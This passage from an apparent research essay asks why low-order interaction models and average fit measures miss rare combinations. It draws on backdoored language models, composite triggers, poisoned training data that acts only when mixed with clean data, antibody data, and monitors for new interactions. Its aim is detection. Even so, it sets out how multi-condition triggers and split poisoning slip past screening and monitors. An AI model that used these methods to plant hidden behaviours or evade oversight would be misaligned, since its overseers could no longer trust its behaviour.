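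The results differ for parity. When the label was whether an odd number of three statements were true, degree two never exceeded 0.68, while degree three reached at least 0.999 at every layer tested. A more natural label is the exclusive-or of number agreement and verb tense, which is a parity of three properties. The single product reached about 0.80 on this label. Lee and Kondor report only linear and degree-two classifiers for it, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap a cubic term would close.

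### A refusal that does not match the prompt

The same paper includes a safety case that depends on a pair. A model makes a policy error if it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The error is an exclusive-or of two properties: the prompt is risky, or the model refuses, but not both. With R = 1 for a harmful prompt and F = 1 for a refusal,

error = R + F − 2RF

If all four combinations are equally common, neither property predicts an error by itself. Half of the harmful prompts lead to errors, and so do half of the harmless ones. The same holds for refusals and answers. The best sum of the two properties' single effects predicts 0.5 for every combination, and their interaction accounts for all of the variation. In a synthetic version of this test, a linear probe performed at chance and a quadratic probe was always right.

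With real prompts and responses, the linear classifier did much better than chance. Lee and Kondor ran Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each under a strict and a permissive system prompt. They trained one probe for risk and another for refusal, then combined the two scores. The linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.976 with one product term and 0.974 with all degree-two terms.

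Unequal frequencies can explain why the linear classifier did so well. The shares below are invented, and the last column is the best prediction from single effects.

| Prompt | Response | Share of cases | Error | Predicted from single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 40% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Harmful | Answer | 10% | 1 | 0.83 |
| Harmless | Answer | 49% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1% | 1 | −0.75 |

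Single effects now explain 64% of the variation, although the rule has not changed. Most errors are answers to harmful prompts, and a weighted sum can detect "risky and not refused". These shares give an AUROC of 0.909, very close to the measured value.

The linear classifier gets every refusal of a harmless prompt wrong, ranking it as less likely to be an error than any correct response. With perfect probes, the classifier's AUROC equals the fraction of errors that are of the common kind, compliance with a harmful prompt. A value of 0.906 is therefore what one would see if the classifier missed the other 9.4% of errors completely. Anyone using such a monitor should measure its accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of prompt (harmful or harmless) and response (refusal or compliance).

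## Rare combinations that a good average fit misses

The linear monitor for policy errors could score well while missing every refusal of a harmless prompt, because those refusals were rare. R² has a similar weakness because it weights each error by how often the combination occurs. A pairwise model can explain more than 99% of the variation and still be badly wrong about a combination that occurs once in a thousand tests, and a hidden behaviour may depend on such a combination.

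### How a conjunction divides among orders

A conjunction is a response that equals 1 when k particular components are all on and 0 otherwise. Suppose each component is on with probability p, independently of the others. The interaction among any j of the k components is 1 when the other k − j are all on and 0 otherwise, so its average is p^(k−j). Ma and colleagues prove that, for independent components, a group of j contributes the square of its average interaction times [p(1 − p)]^j to the variance. There are C(k, j) such groups, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. Dividing their total by the variance of the whole response, which is p^k(1 − p^k), gives

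share of order j = C(k, j) × p^(k−j) × (1 − p)^j / (1 − p^k)

When each component is on half the time, this simplifies to C(k, j)/(2^k − 1).

The share of order j equals the probability that exactly j of the k components are off, given that at least one is off. A pairwise model therefore does well on a conjunction if most incomplete combinations are missing only one or two components. The table gives the combined share of single effects and pairs.

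| Components needed | Each on 1% of the time | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 48% | 98% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.00004% | 5% | 89% |

Most of the network tests described so far turn each component on half the time, but in ordinary use nearly all the features in an SAE dictionary are off on any given input. If each component is on only 1% of the time, a three-way conjunction that looks 86% low-order in those tests is 97% third-order.

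### A jump that needs ten components

Suppose a test has 16 components. Six of them produce the ordinary behaviour, which has a variance of 1. Single effects and pairwise interactions describe this behaviour exactly. The other ten have no effect unless all ten are on, and then the response increases by 3, which is three standard deviations of the ordinary behaviour.

With each component on half the time, all ten are on together in one of 1,024 combinations, so the jump adds 9 × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or 0.0088, to the variance. The best pairwise model explains 55/1,023 of that added variance and misses the remaining 0.0083. Its R² is 1 − 0.0083/1.0088, or about 0.992.

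The best model with terms up to order r predicts a fraction of the jump equal to the probability that at most r of the components are off. With pairs, this fraction is (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, so the model predicts a jump of 0.16 instead of 3. In every other combination, it is wrong by at most 0.11. Adding all the triples raises R² only from 0.992 to 0.993 and the predicted jump only to 0.52. A tester who checks whether the next order improves the fit would probably conclude that no higher-order interactions remain to be found.

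These figures assume a complete table. A random sample of 384 combinations, the size that Ma and colleagues use, has a 31% chance of including one with all ten on, and the 128 combinations held out for testing have only a 12% chance. If no such combination is in the sample, the pairwise model fits perfectly and its held-out R² is 1. If one appears only among the held-out combinations, R² drops to about 0.93, entirely because of that one error. If it is among the 256 used for fitting, the 137 coefficients adjust to fit it and absorb about half of the jump, so the error there looks smaller than it should. A sample needs about 3,100 random combinations to have a 95% chance of including one with all ten on.

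Real conditions can be much rarer than this. If a behaviour needs three independent conditions that each hold for 1% of requests, a jump of 3 adds nine millionths to the variance. The best pairwise model then has an R² of 0.99999 but predicts a jump of 0.09 instead of 3. The combination would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests, and more often if someone who knows the conditions supplies them together.

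### Triggers with several conditions

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that correct a user's wrong suggestion unless the prompt contains a planted phrase, in which case they agree with it. When the backdoor works, the phrase almost always makes the model agree, while accuracy on prompts without the phrase stays at about 0.88. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. Reporting the phrase's success rate separately from accuracy on other prompts keeps an average from hiding the backdoor, but only someone who already has the phrase can measure its success rate.

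According to *LoRAScan* (2026), some backdoors respond to any one of several triggers, and others need every part of a composite trigger. If each trigger or part is present half the time in a test, both kinds have the same variance shares, because swapping the labels "on" and "off" turns one into the other. If each is present only 1% of the time, 99% of the variance is first-order for a backdoor that responds to any one of three triggers, while 97% is third-order for one that needs all three parts. A tester who changes one thing at a time in an ordinary prompt would find the first kind after trying any one of its triggers, but would miss the second.

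Planted triggers in published studies range from a single phrase to several required parts, but the number of parts is a poor guide to the interaction order. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words, split into nine tokens, switch a model's output from English to French. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time. Four of the other five word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens so that the words broke up, only 12% of prompts favoured French. They state that all three words must be present but report no test with one word left out, so the results do not show whether the trigger is a strict three-way conjunction.

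In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger words also set off harmful responses from the backdoored model, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Researchers choose how many conditions trigger a planted backdoor, so these backdoors cannot show how many an unplanned trigger would need. The trolley-problem failure described in the background section was unplanned and depended on a combination of four words. It shows that such cases occur, but not how common they are.

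### Training data that is harmless until mixed

Sets of training data can interact too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added. In one experiment, a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a particular name. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed the lists with ones the unmodified model had written for other users, the model trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned the name and on none of the others.

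The table gives the results of this and three other experiments, all with the trigger present at test time.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data only | Clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The German result is close to a three-way conjunction. The response stays at zero unless the poisoned data, the clean data and the name in the prompt are all present. Measured from the state with none of them, the third-order interaction is 72 percentage points and every lower-order term is zero. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the training examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings.

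They explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appears together with the name, so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training that favours small changes assigns German to the task, because the task affects more of the input and therefore needs a smaller adjustment. The clean data contains the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the model passes on to prompts with the name is

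L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists assigning the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values for these constants, L rises from 3% to 76% as the clean data is added, close to the measured rise from 0% to 72%. This match is weak evidence for the explanation because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

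The ablations are better evidence. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%, as the formula predicts for unrelated data. But the formula cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. The language experiments used only these two small models and mostly trained a limited set of added weights. The rise in misaligned answers is the most worrying result but also the smallest. It is measured at the point in each training run where the rate was highest.

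Anyone who screens datasets one at a time could approve both the poisoned and the clean data. Testing every pair from 20 sources would take 190 training runs, and testing every triple would take 1,140. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardizing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

### Antibodies that need eight mutations

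Complete protein tables, which cover every variant, contain the same kind of rare combination. Three of the datasets discussed earlier come from the influenza antibody CR9114. In *Binding affinity landscapes constrain the evolution of broadly neutralizing anti-influenza antibodies*, Phillips, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) made all 65,536 combinations of 16 of its mutations and measured how well each bound proteins from three kinds of influenza. Of these combinations, 97% bound the H1 protein, but only 11% bound H3 and 0.3% bound influenza B.

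Three mutations were each present in over 90% of the variants that bound H3, and eight were each present in over 90% of those that bound influenza B. If having all three mutations were necessary and sufficient for binding H3, and having all eight were for influenza B, 1/8 of the variants (12.5%) would bind H3 and 1/256 (0.39%) would bind influenza B, close to the observed fractions. Single-mutation effects and pairwise interactions would then explain only 14% of the variance in whether a variant binds influenza B.

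A low-order model can still look adequate for influenza B. Phillips and colleagues left the eight required mutations out of the fitted model. Cross-validation then selected a model with only single effects for influenza B, compared with interactions up to fifth order for H1. This is partly because few variants bind influenza B, which leaves little data for estimating interactions. Someone who saw only the selected orders might wrongly conclude that influenza B has the simplest binding rules of the three. Network researchers could make the same mistake by fitting a model only to prompts on which a behaviour already occurs.

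*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* suggests that each of these mutations is neutral on its own, but this is uncertain. Phillips and colleagues recorded any binding weaker than their detection limit as equal to the limit, so a mutation that improved binding but left it below the limit would also look neutral.

The required mutations are also nested. Mutations that improve binding to H1 are required to bind H3, and those required to bind H3 are required to bind influenza B. An antibody could therefore collect them in stages, even though most produce no visible binding to influenza B along the way. *Hierarchical sequence-affinity landscapes shape the evolution of breadth* finds a similar hierarchy in another influenza antibody, CH65. Measuring related responses is likewise useful for a tester, because a partial combination may change one of them before it changes the response of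 interest.

Checking only the common response can also miss damage to a rare one. In *Vulnerability in the breadth evolution of an influenza broadly neutralizing antibody*, Dailey, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that many mutations in the antibody CR9114 that barely affect or even improve its binding to H1 weaken its binding to H3 and influenza B.

### Checks beyond the average

The easiest addition to R² is a list of the largest held-out errors and the combinations that produced them. In the ten-component example, a complete table would show one error of 2.84 and no other above 0.11. Ma and colleagues' main results give average errors and several measures of ranking, but not the largest errors. Park and colleagues counted the protein variants with large errors, which is a useful example to follow. However, the list can only include tested combinations, and when measurements are noisy,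 some large errors will be due to chance.

Testing the state with every component on takes only one more run. In tests that remove active features from a prompt, that state is the unmodified prompt. If the prompt contains the trigger, removing any one of the ten features lowers the response by 3, so 16 single removals identify all ten. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the features are already off, and removing others reveals nothing. The tester then has to add features, which can push the network into states it wouldn't otherwise reach. Testing the all-on state also misses a trigger that needs nine components on and a tenth off.

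Testers who suspect particular conditions can sample them more often. The table shows what happens in the ten-component example when the ten components are on more often and the other six are still on half the time.

| On-rate of the ten | Expected samples with all ten on, out of 384 | R² of the best pairwise model | Predicted jump (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.992 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 22 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
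| 90% | 134 | 0.93 | 2.79 |

At 75%, the failure is obvious from R² alone.

One can also search for the inputs on which the model's prediction is most wrong. A search that changes one component at a time, keeping any change that increases the error, works only if partial combinations have some effect. In the example, the network's response is the same whether none or nine of the ten components are on, so the search gets no guidance. The largest error it finds is also only a lower bound on the largest that exists.

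Internal activations can show where to look. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the two models' activations still differ strongly on new prompts, the suspect model may contain a computation that the ordinary prompts did not trigger. They tested this on 518 groups of prompts, using models with known hidden behaviours.

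One of these models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Each half of the condition therefore raised the score, although neither half alone triggers the behaviour.

The clearest two-condition case is a model that gives slanted political answers only if the user both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7. This was the smallest separation among the eight backdoored models, though that may be because the near misses also scored high.

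Haselhorst and colleagues warn that arbitrary triggers, such as a memorized string of characters, have no related prompts that would reveal them, and that a model is not proven safe when the method flags nothing. A person also has to check the groups the method does flag, because its 5% threshold, applied to 518 groups, flags about 26 even if nothing is wrong.

### Flagging interactions that are new

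A monitor could also watch for interactions that were absent when people checked the model's behaviour carefully. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, provide the mathematics for any function of several inputs. For two inputs X and Y, let T be the average response when the two are drawn together, as they occur in the data, and let A be the average when each is drawn separately. The interaction at one particular input (x, y) is

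f(x, y) − (average of f over X, with y fixed) − (average of f over Y, with x fixed) + 2A − T

and the average interaction is T − A. The expansion built from terms for one input is the Generalized Wick Product Decomposition (GWPD), and the one for averages is the Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD).

Suppose two conditions each hold for 1% of inputs, independently, and the response rises by 3 when both hold. For an input that meets both, the interaction is 3 − 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.0003, or about 2.94, which is almost the entire rise. The average interaction is zero, because drawing independent conditions together or separately gives the same average response. If the conditions later start to occur together, on 1% of inputs, T rises to 0.03 while A stays at 0.0003, so the average interaction becomes about 0.03. Detecting that change would take several thousand inputs if ordinary variation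 has a standard deviation of 1, but the GWPD term is large on the first input that meets both conditions.

In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose measuring the contributions of inputs or components on thoroughly supervised data and again after deployment. A small change in one component's contribution may be harmless, but a new interaction would be a different kind of change. For example, they suggest that a model's deception of its overseers might show up as a surprising interaction between the parts that reason about outcomes the overseers will check. The post reports no experiment, so it is unclear how often such a monitor would catch real problems or raise false alarms.

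MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a much smaller check for when measuring every interaction is impractical. The tester changes a whole set of components at once and compares the effect with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. For 16 components, this takes 18 runs: one with everything off, 16 with a single component on, and one with everything on. Those 18 runs would reveal the ten-component jump, which 384 random combinations would probably miss.

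The result does not show which components interact or at what order, and opposite interactions can cancel. If one pair adds 2 and another subtracts 2, the joint change still equals the sum of the single effects, even though both pairs interact. Testing the 120 pairs as well makes it possible to predict the all-on state from single and pairwise effects. Any difference between that prediction and the measured all-on state must come from higher-order interactions, though these can also cancel each other.

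### When a single signal is enough

A behaviour that needs many conditions in the prompt may still have a single strong signal inside the network. In the language-switching model studied by Kulumba and colleagues, a nine-token trigger makes the output switch to French. Recognition of the trigger is spread across early attention heads, none of which accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. By the last few layers, the signal is at one token position. Corrupting the activation there removes nearly all of the switch to French, although it can also make the output incoherent.

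*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar evidence for SAE features, from the same family of models. Removing selected features suppressed the language switch, and activating features associated with the trigger could cause a switch on clean prompts, mainly into French. The trigger seems to use the model's existing language features, so a tester who watches those features may not need to know how many words activate them. Haselhorst and colleagues also cite work in which linear probes predicted when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

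These signals are less useful to a tester who does not know what to look for. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English, and between layers 17 and 26 the probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the signal was already affecting the output. *LLM Forensics* warns that a feature active only on triggered prompts may just respond to the trigger's text or to the language the model has already chosen. A tester has to remove the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

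Even so, a blind search for high-order interactions is usually a worse place to start. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 733 billion triples, so a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag about 733,000 of them by chance. Methods such as SPEX that look for a few large coefficients would not help much with the ten-component jump, because the Walsh expansion spreads the jump across 1,024 coefficients of only 0.003 each.

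A deployed monitor faces a similar problem. Suppose one request in a million contains a dangerous combination, and the monitor catches all of these but also flags one in 1,000 harmless requests. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. Higher-order tests are more practical when the tester has a short list of suspected conditions. With ten conditions, each either present or absent, a tester can run all 1,024 combinations, including the one that a random sample would probably miss.
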